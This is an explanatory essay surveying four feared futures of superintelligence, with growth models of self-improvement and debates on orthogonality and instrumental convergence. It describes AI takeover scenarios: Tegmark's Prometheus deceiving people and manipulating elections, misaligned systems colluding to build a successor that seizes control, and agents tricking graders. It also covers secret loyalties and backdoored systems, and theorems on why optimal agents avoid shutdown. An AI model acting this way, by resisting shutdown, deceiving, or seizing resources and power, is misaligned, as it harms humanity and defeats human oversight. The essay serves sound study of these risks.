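# Four possible futures of artificial superintelligence: indifferent goals, a single owner, government seizure, and war between rivals

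## The four futures and the questions that separate them

Artificial superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive field. Nobody has built such a system, but writers have asked since the 1960s what would happen if somebody did, and four bad outcomes recur in their answers. A self-improving system could pursue a goal that does not include human welfare, one person or a small group could keep control of the system, a government could seize it, or rival developers could fight. These are scenarios rather than forecasts, and each would happen only if every step leading to it did.

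Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) treat AGI as the stage before superintelligence, which they say may be as far beyond people as people are beyond frogs. They report that many experts now expect AGI within a decade and that a few say it has already arrived. They also note that AI coding agents play a large part in AI engineering in 2026, which is arguably an early case of AI speeding up its own development.

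### Where the scenarios come from

The idea that AI might accelerate its own development goes back to the British mathematician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this rapid, self-reinforcing progress an "intelligence explosion". He was hopeful about it, and opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

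People often remember Good's line that the first such machine would be the last invention humans need ever make, but tend to forget his condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Most of the later dispute is about that condition, and the rest is about speed. Good argued that a better machine was possible, but he didn't settle how much better each generation would be or how soon it would come. Those are questions for growth models of self-improvement.

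Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, described one possible outcome of an intelligence explosion in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). A singleton is a world in which one decision-maker, human or artificial, holds final control. It can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. The term is neutral, and a democratic world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. A good singleton could end arms races, but a bad one would be worse than a bad state because no better-run neighbour could overtake it, no foreign army could intervene, and people would have nowhere to emigrate to. Bostrom thought that a bad singleton with good enough surveillance might last for ever.

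In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom connected the singleton with a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. The holder might decline to use that lead, so having it does not guarantee a singleton, which is a settled order. Nations could also, in principle, create a singleton by treaty without any of them having led. The book considers the alternative too, a multipolar outcome in which several superintelligent systems or their owners hold comparable power.

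Three years later the physicist Max Tegmark (2017) opened *Life 3.0* with a story about a company team that takes over in secret. *The Last Invention of Man*, an extract published in Nautilus, describes the early steps. The team has read Good, so it makes its system, Prometheus, extraordinary at one task, programming AI systems. They start it at 9 a.m. on a Friday. By 10 a.m. it has redesigned itself once, and by 2 p.m. the fifth version has beaten all their benchmarks. Prometheus then earns about $1 million a day doing small paid tasks online under false names. An animation business follows and brings in more than $100 million a day after three months. Human engineers then build new hardware from research reports that they believe other humans wrote. In the ending, as retold in Impett's *Prometheus Wired*, Prometheus manipulates elections through online media and brings about a world state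 that the company runs.

The story is useful because the team worries about nearly everything that later writers worry about. They keep Prometheus off the internet, and give up the profitable market in computer games, because they cannot tell how its goals will change as it redesigns itself. Their chief executive warns that powerful governments would shut the project down or steal the code. They go ahead anyway because they are convinced that someone less idealistic would otherwise build a superintelligence first. The story is not evidence, however, and its heroes are very lucky.

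### The four futures

A self-improving system could end up with an indifferent goal, one that gives human interests no weight but involves no hostility to people. Such a system is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from those its developers intended. Because most large undertakings need energy, computers and raw material, the system would gather them, eventually leaving too little for people to live on. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a superintelligence that covers the Earth's surface with data centres and power infrastructure.

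Single-owner control requires no such failure, because the system follows its instructions. Those instructions come from one person or a small group, most plausibly the leaders of a frontier developer (a company or project that trains the most capable AI systems). They may hold their exclusive access openly, or they may have given the system a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve them, while their colleagues and government still believe it serves everyone.

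In a state seizure the system is just as obedient, but a government gains effective control of the developer or its systems. It might take over the company, or only the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. Some people call this "state capture", but political scientists use that phrase for the reverse, when private interests control the state. In their sense, a company that used its AI to secretly run a government would have captured the state, and the outcome would be single-owner control.

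War between rivals begins with several developers, or the states behind them, at roughly the same level. They may fight over resources for AI, such as chips and electricity, or because each fears what the others are about to build. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments could go to war, each believing it had a good chance of winning.

### Three questions

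Three questions separate these futures. Does one project get far ahead of all the others? Do the superintelligence's makers determine its goals? Who directs it?

If one project gets far ahead and its makers fail to determine the AI's goals, the AI holds the decisive strategic advantage, and humanity's future depends on whatever goals it happens to have. If the makers succeed, the advantage belongs to whoever gives the AI orders, and it matters a great deal whether that is a founder or a head of state. If no project gets far ahead, power stays divided, which leads to war only if the rivals have some reason to fight when they could bargain.

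Technical alignment research addresses only one of these questions. Amadori and colleagues describe the alignment problem as ensuring that a superintelligence acts in accordance with its operators' goals. Solving it would remove the danger of indifferent goals, but it would not stop a tyrannical operator and might even help one, since a tyrant needs a system that obeys.

The answers can also change over time. A company can lead for a year and then lose its lead or its independence. A war between rivals can end with a winner, and it then matters who, if anyone, commands the winner's systems. Amadori and colleagues describe possible "snap coups" inside a state that has won the race, in which an engineer or a cyberattack inserts a backdoor into the state's superintelligence and whoever holds the key can overturn any political or military authority. Government seizure would then become single-owner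 control, possibly overnight.

### Another way of dividing the future

Whether one project gets far ahead depends partly on how fast AI improves and how many leading developers there are. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, uses these two variables as the axes of a grid. Progress is either fast, with automated research leading to fully autonomous general-purpose agents, or gradual, levelling off into narrower products. Development is either centralised under one dominant actor or decentralised among competitors. Özcan and colleagues place five scenarios on the grid and caution that the axes are loosely defined and the positions approximate. The online edition, *The future of AI*, gives each scenario two endings.

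| Scenario | Endings | Nearest outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plateau | A bright winter | No superintelligence |
| | Decentralised mayhem | No superintelligence, but a wave of automated hacking |
| Big AI | The agent economy | No superintelligence; open European systems compete with American ones |
| | Silicon blackmail | No superintelligence; a few American firms can cripple Europe by leaving |
| Diplomacy | Licensed utopia | Human control under an international treaty |
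| | Unstable pause | US–China rivalry resumes |
| Arms race | Hot war | War between rivals |
| | Multipolar world | Uneasy balance of three blocs |
| Take-off | The cognitive revolution | Slow loss of human influence |
| | Loss of control | Takeover by misaligned systems |

The grid captures the conditions for a runaway lead better than a yes or no would, but it leaves out the system's goals and who is in charge. The two Take-off endings, for example, share the same history up to 2030 and then differ in whether the systems' apparent loyalty is real. None of the ten endings leaves a single person or government in sole command of a superintelligence, although events in two of the scenarios could lead there. In Take-off, the American president grows uneasy about the power building up inside the leading company, and in Arms race, he brings three companies into a secret project in government-owned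 data centres.

"Loss of control" also shows that having no clear leader does not protect the world against misalignment. In that ending, American and Chinese companies have released many superintelligent systems, most of them misaligned and each with its own goal. The systems avoid open conflict because they fear mutual destruction. After months of negotiation, they build a joint successor whose goals are a weighted compromise among theirs. The successor takes over, turning a multipolar world into a singleton without the rival AIs ever fighting.

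### What the four futures leave out

Some of the endings in the table belong to none of the four futures. One is a stable balance among several powers, with people still in control of their systems. "Multipolar world" comes closest to this, though its balance is not very stable. In that scenario, Chinese ships encircle Taiwan, a nuclear standoff follows, and the United States agrees to pause some military AI programmes if China does the same. Outside auditors move into data centres and chip factories. The European Union, which argues that it cannot monitor what it does not understand, becomes the third bloc. Neither superpower can be sure the other is complying, and everyone hopes to hold out for two more years, until tamper-proof chips can replace the existing ones.

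People could also lose their influence slowly, without anyone seizing it. In the mechanism Amadori and colleagues describe, organisations hand decisions to AI systems because the systems are faster and cheaper, and organisations that hesitate fall behind, above all in war. In "The cognitive revolution", human leaders approve recommendations they no longer know how to judge, and many citizens drop out of politics, though they are healthier, safer and richer than ever. It is debatable whether this is a catastrophe. We can't identify this future using the three questions above, because nobody takes anything.

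The remaining possibility is that superintelligence does not arrive. In the Plateau scenario, capabilities flatten by late 2026 as developers run out of good training data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose patience. However, Rendall and colleagues report that estimates of AGI's arrival date have quickly moved earlier in recent years. That counts against the scenario's dates more than against the idea of a plateau, since progress could still stall before superintelligence.

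### Who expects what

Amadori and colleagues identified three "doctrines" in public statements by researchers, executives and officials. According to the dominance doctrine, the first actor to build superintelligence gains a decisive strategic advantage. Automated research widens a small lead until nobody can close it, and the leader uses it to develop weapons, such as missile defences or cyberattacks that cancel an opponent's nuclear deterrent. They give Leopold Aschenbrenner, author of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, as the clearest example of a believer. Believers in the extinction doctrine, of whom the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky is their clearest example, accept most of this account of speed and power. But they expect people to lose control of superintelligence, with human extinction or permanent disempowerment as the likely result.

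Adherents of the replacement doctrine reject the premise of both. They expect AI to take over many or most human tasks, but they also expect sovereign states to survive and people to keep taking part in the economy, at least as consumers. They include Yann LeCun, a pioneer of current AI methods, and others who think today's approach will not reach AGI. Their predictions about employment range from new jobs replacing the old ones to almost no human employment.

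On the three questions, believers in dominance expect one project to get far ahead and its makers to determine its goals. Believers in extinction expect the makers to fail to do so. The replacement camp doubts that any lead could be decisive, and it has some support from scholars who take superintelligence seriously. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against a superintelligent attacker.

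Amadori and colleagues admit that their sorting is rough. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, appears under all three headings because he has written that a temporary lead could become a durable one, gives substantial odds to catastrophe, and in another essay describes AI curing most diseases in a world whose political order survives. Amadori and colleagues themselves want international limits on AI development, and they do not want governments to wait for agreement on the stakes.

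No doctrine is devoted to war between rivals. War appears as a danger in the pursuit of dominance, because a state that expects to lose everything to the first superintelligence has a motive to attack before anyone builds it. The dominance doctrine also does not settle who would rule inside the winning country. Its adherents mostly write of America or China prevailing, treating each country as a single actor.

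## How self-improvement could put one project far ahead

A project could get far ahead of its rivals if its AI systems did the research that improves AI. Suppose a company trains a model good enough to replace its own researchers. It runs many copies of the model, which look for ways to get the same performance from less computing. When they find some, the company can run more copies on its existing computers or train a more capable model for the same money. The larger or more capable workforce then looks for the next improvement.

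Bostrom's *Superintelligence* expresses the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. As the system takes over more of the work, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. Growth is then exponential if recalcitrance stays constant, but peters out if recalcitrance rises quickly enough. The fraction helps organise the dispute, but neither quantity has an agreed unit, so we can't use it to calculate how long self-improvement would take.

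### A growth model

Economists have a version with numbers in it. It descends from a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995, and the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains how recent writers have adapted it to AI. Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much AI work a given computer can do, and let R be the amount of research labour. A' is the speed at which A rises, so A'/A is its growth rate. Leaving out a constant, the model is:

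A'/A = R^λ · A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) is at most 1. It accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work when many work at the same time, so doubling their number less than doubles what they get done. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find, because researchers tend to find the easy ones first.

Now let AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of computers. Better software means proportionally more AI labour, so R is proportional to A and the growth rate becomes A^(λ−β). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there is twice as much labour, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder. Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β. Writers often put this as a ratio, r = λ/β, and ask whether r exceeds 1. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, but the threshold is the same.)

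If λ = 0.6 and the first doubling of the software takes four months, the pace of later doublings depends on β. With β = 0.3, r is 2 and each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the one before. The second takes 3.2 months, the third 2.6, and the infinite series adds up to about 21 months. With β = 0.9, r is two-thirds and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the one before, though the software never stops improving. Ten doublings, a factor of about 1,000, take 19 months in the first case and ten years in the second.

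Real limits would stop the first series before month 21. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field expects a true infinity, and he lists several possible limits on growth. The best possible silicon chip may be far below the physical limits of computing, the best possible neural network may make poor use of the chips it runs on, and the available training data may leave out most of what there is to know in some domains. The model could still describe growth before it reaches such a limit, and that period might include many doublings within a few months.

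The model also covers gains in efficiency, not in intelligence. Ord calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent.

### What three months are worth

Suppose two projects follow the same curve and one is three months behind. If software quality doubles every four months, the leader's software is better by a factor of 2^(3/4), or about 1.7. If it doubles every half-month, three months contain six doublings and the factor is 64. The same three-month delay therefore leaves the follower much further behind in quality, even though it has not slowed down or made a mistake.

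The figure of 64 assumes a doubling every half-month for the full three months. In the accelerating example above, the leader reaches that pace after about 19 months and is then only about 12 times ahead, because it grew more slowly for most of the previous three months. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines hundreds of millions of AGIs fitting a decade of algorithmic progress, a factor of 100,000 or more, into a year or less. If software improved by a steady factor of 100,000 a year, it would double every 22 days, and a three-month lead would similarly put the leader about 18 times ahead.

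A rival can make up for less efficient software with more chips, but only up to a point. If the leader's software is 1.7 times as efficient, a rich company or a government might manage to get the 1.7 times as many chips it needs to keep up, but a 64-fold gap would require 64 times as many. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year. At that rate, the stock takes about three and a half years to grow 64-fold.

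All this assumes that the follower stays three months behind. It might fall further back if the leader stopped selling its best models and publishing its methods. It might also jump forward by stealing the leader's weights, and Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. If the leader's software reaches a ceiling and stops improving, a rival on the same curve catches up three months later. Self-improvement is therefore more effective at widening the gap than at prolonging it, and a leader that wanted to dominate would have to do so before the gap closed.

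### Whether r exceeds 1

If software has been improving at a steady rate, dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency (how little computing it takes to train a model to a given standard) by the growth rate of research effort gives an estimate of r. Cunningham and colleagues take both efficiency and effort to have tripled every year, which puts r at about 1, the threshold.

Both numbers are uncertain. The collected estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5 times a year, for small models and counting only the first stage of training, to ten times a year for the whole process. If research effort triples annually, r is about 0.4 on the lowest estimate and 2.1 on the highest. Research effort is also hard to measure. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown two- or threefold a year, but not all employees are researchers, and there is no public data on how much the companies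 spend running AI systems to do research.

Some philosophers think the burden of proof should fall on those who predict rapid self-improvement. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that leading defenders of the hypothesis have not given enough support for the growth it requires, in which self-improving agents quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Bostrom, for example, suggested that a system might leap ahead by absorbing far more data. Thorstad accepts that this would help, but points out that humanity collectively has this knowledge already and has made only limited progress with it.

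Evidence from older industries also favours caution, since steady progress in fields from agriculture to semiconductors has required more and more research effort. This shows that β is greater than zero, but the sceptic's case requires β to be greater than λ, and the history of agriculture can't establish that for AI. Software that is twice as efficient doubles the number of AI researchers a computer can run, and better seeds have no such effect on the number of plant breeders.

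The more serious problem is that AI researchers also need chips, because they test ideas by training models. By one estimate, only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest went to experiments. If the number of AI researchers doubles and the number of chips stays the same, each researcher has half as much computing for experiments. They might compensate by choosing their experiments better. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to estimate how far labour can replace computing in AI research, but their results were inconclusive.

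More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, which would get around the problem if small tests were a reliable guide to large models. They may not be. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms have improved faster for frontier models (2.5 times a year) than for small ones (1.5 times). In the extreme case, automated researchers would produce better algorithms that were useless until somebody built larger data centres. But researchers may have found algorithms that work best on large computers because they expected their computers to keep growing. If that growth stopped, they would have reason to look for other kinds.

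Partial automation could also produce a burst of progress that then stops. If training a model involves two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, even eliminating the cost of that process only halves the total. Cunningham and colleagues, who call these bursts "growth spurts", expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as when it makes existing code run faster, and less with designing new architectures. For similar reasons, they think an acceleration confined to tasks like programming and mathematics is more likely in the near term than one across the board. A company with such a lead might be years ahead in software but hardly ahead in running a factory or a negotiation.

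### How long one round takes

Another weakness of the growth model is that it assumes growth compounds at every instant. A real developer has to design, train and test a system before that system can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that growth can pass every finite level by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough to fit infinitely many cycles into a finite period. The size of the gain in each cycle hardly matters, so long as the gains add up without limit.

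He illustrates this with a toy model from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. In it, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. On the faster computers, the next doubling takes one year, then six months, and after four years they have finished infinitely many. If every doubling took two years, they would have finished only two. With rounds of fixed length, even adding the square of the current level each time would give an enormous but finite total at any date.

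Ord thinks it highly unlikely that the time each round of self-improvement takes can get arbitrarily close to zero. A system can rewrite the software tools around a fixed model in seconds, but better training methods take months to develop, and a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips would take decades. Without progress on the slower improvements, the quick ones soon run out. He therefore finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would start at the pace of human researchers and speed up as AI takes over and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a much faster but steady exponential, and finally level off below some ceiling.

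For rivals, the pace of that steady phase matters more than whether a mathematical singularity is possible. If doubling times stop shrinking at two months, a project three months behind faces a leader who remains 2.8 times ahead. If they stop at half a month, the ratio is 64. Ord agrees that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, and would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely. But in an interview with Rob Wiblin (2026), recorded in July, he said that self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, with some stress on "probably".

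### Measurements from 2026

Fast progress alone doesn't show that the self-improvement loop is running. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, similar to the one epidemiologists use for a disease. The number exceeds 1 when improvements feed back into further improvements faster than research gets harder. Progress can be fast while the number is below 1, for instance because investors are paying for more chips, and the number can pass 1 before progress visibly speeds up.

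Even a visible acceleration may depend on how progress is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Because the Elo scale is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Similarly, the length of task that AI systems can complete, a popular measure of progress, could in principle go to infinity, but that would mean only that the systems had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test.

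A more useful question is how much AI systems add to the research itself. Cunningham and colleagues collect the available figures, most of which come from the companies. Researchers at Anthropic estimated in April 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, gave answers between 1.4 and 2 times. Anthropic's engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. These numbers are all rising, but none measures research progress. Engineers can merge more code without learning anything new, and OpenAI's share may have started from almost nothing.

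Anthropic has also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Claude Mythos Preview, its most capable model in April 2026, made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models. This is closer to what the loop requires, because choosing the right experiment takes what people often call taste, and AI systems that lack it could remain dependent on human direction. On technical work, recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they seldom succeed at complex debugging.

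Cunningham and colleagues use these fragments for a rough test, measuring ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines results from many benchmarks. If r is about 1 and the index keeps its historical relationship to computing, the loop sustains itself when one extra point on the index raises research effort by at least 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI now makes researchers four times as productive, each of those points added about 9%. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

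This margin is smaller than it looks, because the 9% is an average over 16 points and most of the benefit probably came late. If all of it came with the last nine points, each of them added about 15% and the loop is already at the threshold. The threshold would also fall, to about 7%, if algorithmic progress were ten times a year instead of three and everything else stayed the same. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and if the true figure is twofold, each point added only 4%. Research output also rises less than engineers' productivity, because labour is only one of its inputs. A self-sustaining loop in late 2026 therefore looks unlikely but is hard to rule out, and the companies hold most of the data needed to settle the question.

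In May 2026, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 some AI system could build its own successor without help. That would fully automate research, but it would not guarantee that progress accelerates. AI does all the research in both of the growth model's worked examples, and progress still slows in the one where r is two-thirds. Forecasters who considered acceleration directly were more doubtful. In a study that METR published in August 2025, experts gave a median 20% chance, and people with strong forecasting records 8%, that the pace of growth in effective computing (chips and software efficiency combined) would triple by 2029.

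### Whether a lead becomes power

A company whose software is 64 times better than anyone else's still lacks military power. Bostrom and Aschenbrenner think that a superintelligence could provide it and turn the lead into a decisive strategic advantage. The hardest obstacle is nuclear deterrence. The leader would need to find and destroy an opponent's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that stopped every missile.

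James Fearon expects countermeasures to protect the deterrent, a view Rendall and colleagues take from his 2025 essay for the RAND Corporation, *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*. The arithmetic makes this plausible, because a country that wants to retaliate needs only a few of its weapons to survive, whereas the attacker must stop practically all of them. If the defender has 500 warheads and the attacker can destroy or intercept 99% of them, five still arrive. The attacker would also be trusting its survival to a system that nobody had used in a nuclear war.

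Production is a further obstacle. Rendall and colleagues cite an argument by Fearon and others that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and manufacturing before they change anything. Even with a perfect design for a missile shield, the leader would still have to build interceptors, sensors and launch sites. If that takes three years and the leader is only three months ahead, its rivals will probably have superintelligence of their own before the shield is ready.

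This argument applies poorly to cyberattacks, which need very little manufacturing. A leader might get into an opponent's command systems within weeks, and Rendall and colleagues note that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised. The defender would also need countermeasures in place beforehand, against methods that nobody on its side had thought of. Fearon's case is therefore much stronger against a superintelligence that arrives over a decade than against one that arrives in a year. Even then, the leader could not be sure it had found every weapon, and it could lose several cities if it missed one submarine.

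A country might also dominate without attacking anyone. If AI systems and robots did most of the work, a larger economy could build more of them and might grow faster than a smaller one. World population is a loose historical precedent. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the very long run, its growth rate was roughly proportional to its size. Suppose, more modestly, that an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size to the power 0.3, the same exponent as in the accelerating example above. A country that starts out twice as large as its rival will be nearly nine times as large by the time its own economy has grown a hundredfold. If both economies grew exponentially at the same rate, it would still be twice as large.

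Nuclear weapons are little help against this, since a threat to start a nuclear war over a rival's growth rate is hard to believe. Trade and imitation would help more. The calculation treats the two economies as isolated from each other, but the smaller one could buy the leader's machines, copy its methods, or hold back minerals that the leader needs. It could also attack while it still had a chance.

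How much the leader needs from other countries depends on the kind of intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes feedback loops in software, chip technology and chip production. A loop in software alone needs only the chips a developer already has, so it would tend to concentrate power in one country or even one company. A loop that includes chip production would spread power more widely because it involves factories and suppliers. It might start slowly but could still become very fast, and it could happen even if software improvements ran out early.

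Physical expansion is also the kind of growth that outsiders can most easily block. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A leader that grew by building would have to get past planning boards, power companies and governments, which would all know about its plans in advance. Outsiders might notice very little if it improved only its software.

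In any case, Fearon's argument is about states deterring other states. A nuclear arsenal does not protect a government from a company inside its own borders, because the government cannot aim missiles at its own capital. A lead too small to overturn the balance of power between America and China could still overturn the balance between a government and the people who run its most advanced AI project.

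## How a narrow goal could lead a superintelligence to displace people

The people who run a leading AI project have an advantage over their government only if their system does what they tell it. If it has some other goal, they are in the same danger as everyone else. The standard example of this danger involves paperclips.

### The paperclip example

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined well-meaning programmers who mistakenly give a superintelligence the top goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It resists any attempt to change that goal and converts first the Earth, then more and more of space, into paperclip factories. Without being hostile to people, it displaces them because they live on the planet it is converting.

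Bostrom used the paperclip example as a thought experiment, not a prediction, to examine whether a powerful system would need malice to destroy humanity. If the argument works, an indifferent goal is enough. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), a short reference article, explains that nobody is likely to build a paperclip maximizer, and that paperclips arouse little emotion, unlike a cure for cancer or victory in a war.

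A system this clever would realise that nobody wanted so many paperclips, and Bostrom would agree. In the same paper, he expects a superintelligence to be better than people at moral questions, so far as reasoning can answer them, and he suggests using it to work out what we really meant by a badly worded request. But the goal of the system in the example is to make paperclips, not to do what its makers meant, so knowing that they wanted something else mainly helps it predict what they will do next.

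In the paper, Bostrom still recommended building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible", because a friendly one could protect people from other dangers, such as the use of advanced nanotechnology in war.

### The argument behind the example

The general argument has four premises:

1. Intelligence and final goals can vary independently. This is the orthogonality thesis.
2. Most final goals are easier to achieve with more resources, continued survival and unchanged goals. This is the best-known form of instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals call for the same means.
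3. People use and occupy resources that the system could use.
4. A sufficiently capable system could take those resources.

If all four are true, a superintelligence with an indifferent goal would have a reason to displace people and the ability to do it. The argument also requires that taking the resources serve the goal better than sharing them or trading for them, a premise writers often leave unstated.

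### Whether intelligence brings good goals

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which says, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Understanding what people want is different from wanting it for them. A good confidence trickster, for example, understands his victims' hopes very well and uses that understanding to cheat them.

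Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022), they accept that a system could be excellent at finding means to any goal. But the claim that AI will overtake and control people concerns general intelligence, which in humans includes the ability to reflect on goals and give up bad ones. A system that could not ask whether paperclips were worth making would lack that ability, and Müller and Cannon see no reason to assume that a system that could ask would keep making them.

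A superintelligence should be able to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing, but it is less clear why it would reach the same answer we would. Judging a goal requires a standard, and if the system judges its goals by how many paperclips they will produce, it will rate the paperclip goal highly. People usually test their goals against other things they care about, such as their families or their reputations, but a system with only one concern has nothing comparable to use. Müller and Cannon are right that instrumental skill alone doesn't amount to general intelligence, but their conclusion also requires that reflection lead any sufficiently intelligent mind towards concern for people.

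In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung rejects two arguments that it is. The first is that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other. Even if they do, a system might be able to reason about morality without adopting its conclusions as goals, just as an atheist can be an expert on canon law. The second argument combines moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, with moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has some motivation not to do it. A superintelligence would presumably discover the moral facts, and so have some motivation to act on them. But that motivation may be very weak, and a stronger desire can outweigh it. An internalist could also say that a system without this motivation had never made a sincere moral judgement, however accurately it predicted ours.

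The AI researcher Ben Goertzel has a more practical objection. He accepts that strange combinations of intelligence and goals may be possible, but doubts that a real mind would develop that way. He thinks it's misleading to picture a mind as a machine that maximises a fixed reward, because the goals of a complex mind change as it learns and interacts with the world. Even if this is true of many systems, their goals might not change for the better. But his objection does point to a limit of the orthogonality thesis, which is a claim that a superintelligence with an indifferent goal is possible, not an estimate of how likely one is.

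### Means that serve many ends

Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources, improve themselves and keep their goals unchanged. A system built to prove theorems can prove more with more computers, and one built to clean up rivers can clean more with more machines. Both would stop making progress toward their goals if somebody switched them off.

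Bostrom had already explained in the 2003 paper why a system would protect its goals. A system chooses actions by how well they serve its current goals. If its goal is to make paperclips, it wouldn't choose to change that goal to making staples, because fewer paperclips would result. He offered this partly as good news, because a superintelligence that starts out friendly would not deliberately abandon its friendliness. For the same reason, a mistake in the initial goal would be hard to correct. Bostrom also noted that the argument fits people poorly, because we have competing drives and perhaps no top goal.

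J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to test instrumental convergence in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024). He found that if an agent's desires are random, rationality alone biases it towards choices that leave less to chance, towards preserving its desires, and towards choices that give it more options later. But he did not find the other convergent means on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources, and concluded that the biases he did find give at best weak support to predictions of catastrophe. Even the bias towards having more options does not obviously give the agent a reason to disempower people, because doing so might remove options by leaving it with fewer others to interact with.

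Gallow's result averages over all conceivable desires, many of which would concern things that iron and electricity can't affect. Developers want systems that get things done in the world, and a goal such as producing goods or winning contracts gives a much more direct reason to acquire resources. In that respect, the result understates the pressure to acquire resources on the systems people are likely to build. It does show that this pressure comes from the kind of goal a system has, and that rationality alone doesn't create it.

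Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes a different step. He agrees that power would help with a wide range of goals, but says it doesn't follow that a wide range of agents would pursue it, let alone to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help with many of his own goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare.

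This is a good objection to the claim that intelligent agents in general are dangerous, but it doesn't apply to the paperclip maker, which has no second value to hold it back. The dispute then depends on how far an AI's goals are likely to depart from ours. Thorstad points out that a system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. The argument that AI will displace people requires a system that cares far too little about avoiding human disempowerment, or wants something else so badly that it will disempower people to get it.

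### A theorem about avoiding shutdown

The philosophical arguments leave "most goals" vague. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines the phrase mathematically by counting goals.

Suppose a robot has to decide on its first move whether to let its owners switch it off. If it stays on, it can go into any of three rooms and remain there for ever. It has four possible final states: off, room A, room B and room C. The rewards 10, 5, 2 and 1 are assigned to these states, one to each, in any order. A robot that maximises its average reward over unlimited time will choose the state worth 10. The rewards can be arranged in 24 ways, and six of them put the 10 on "off". In the other 18, the best plan is to avoid shutdown.

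With 99 rooms, shutdown would be best in only one case out of 100, because it leads to one final state and staying on leads to many. This holds even if the robot doesn't fear death or value survival for its own sake.

Turner and colleagues proved a general version for environments where shutdown is a state with no exit and the agent has other places to settle. For any reward function, which assigns a reward to each state, avoiding shutdown is optimal under at least half of the ways of rearranging those rewards among the states. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised the figure to at least three-quarters for a small test environment which, like the example above, has three other states where the agent can stay forever. They suggest that in Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it best to die immediately.

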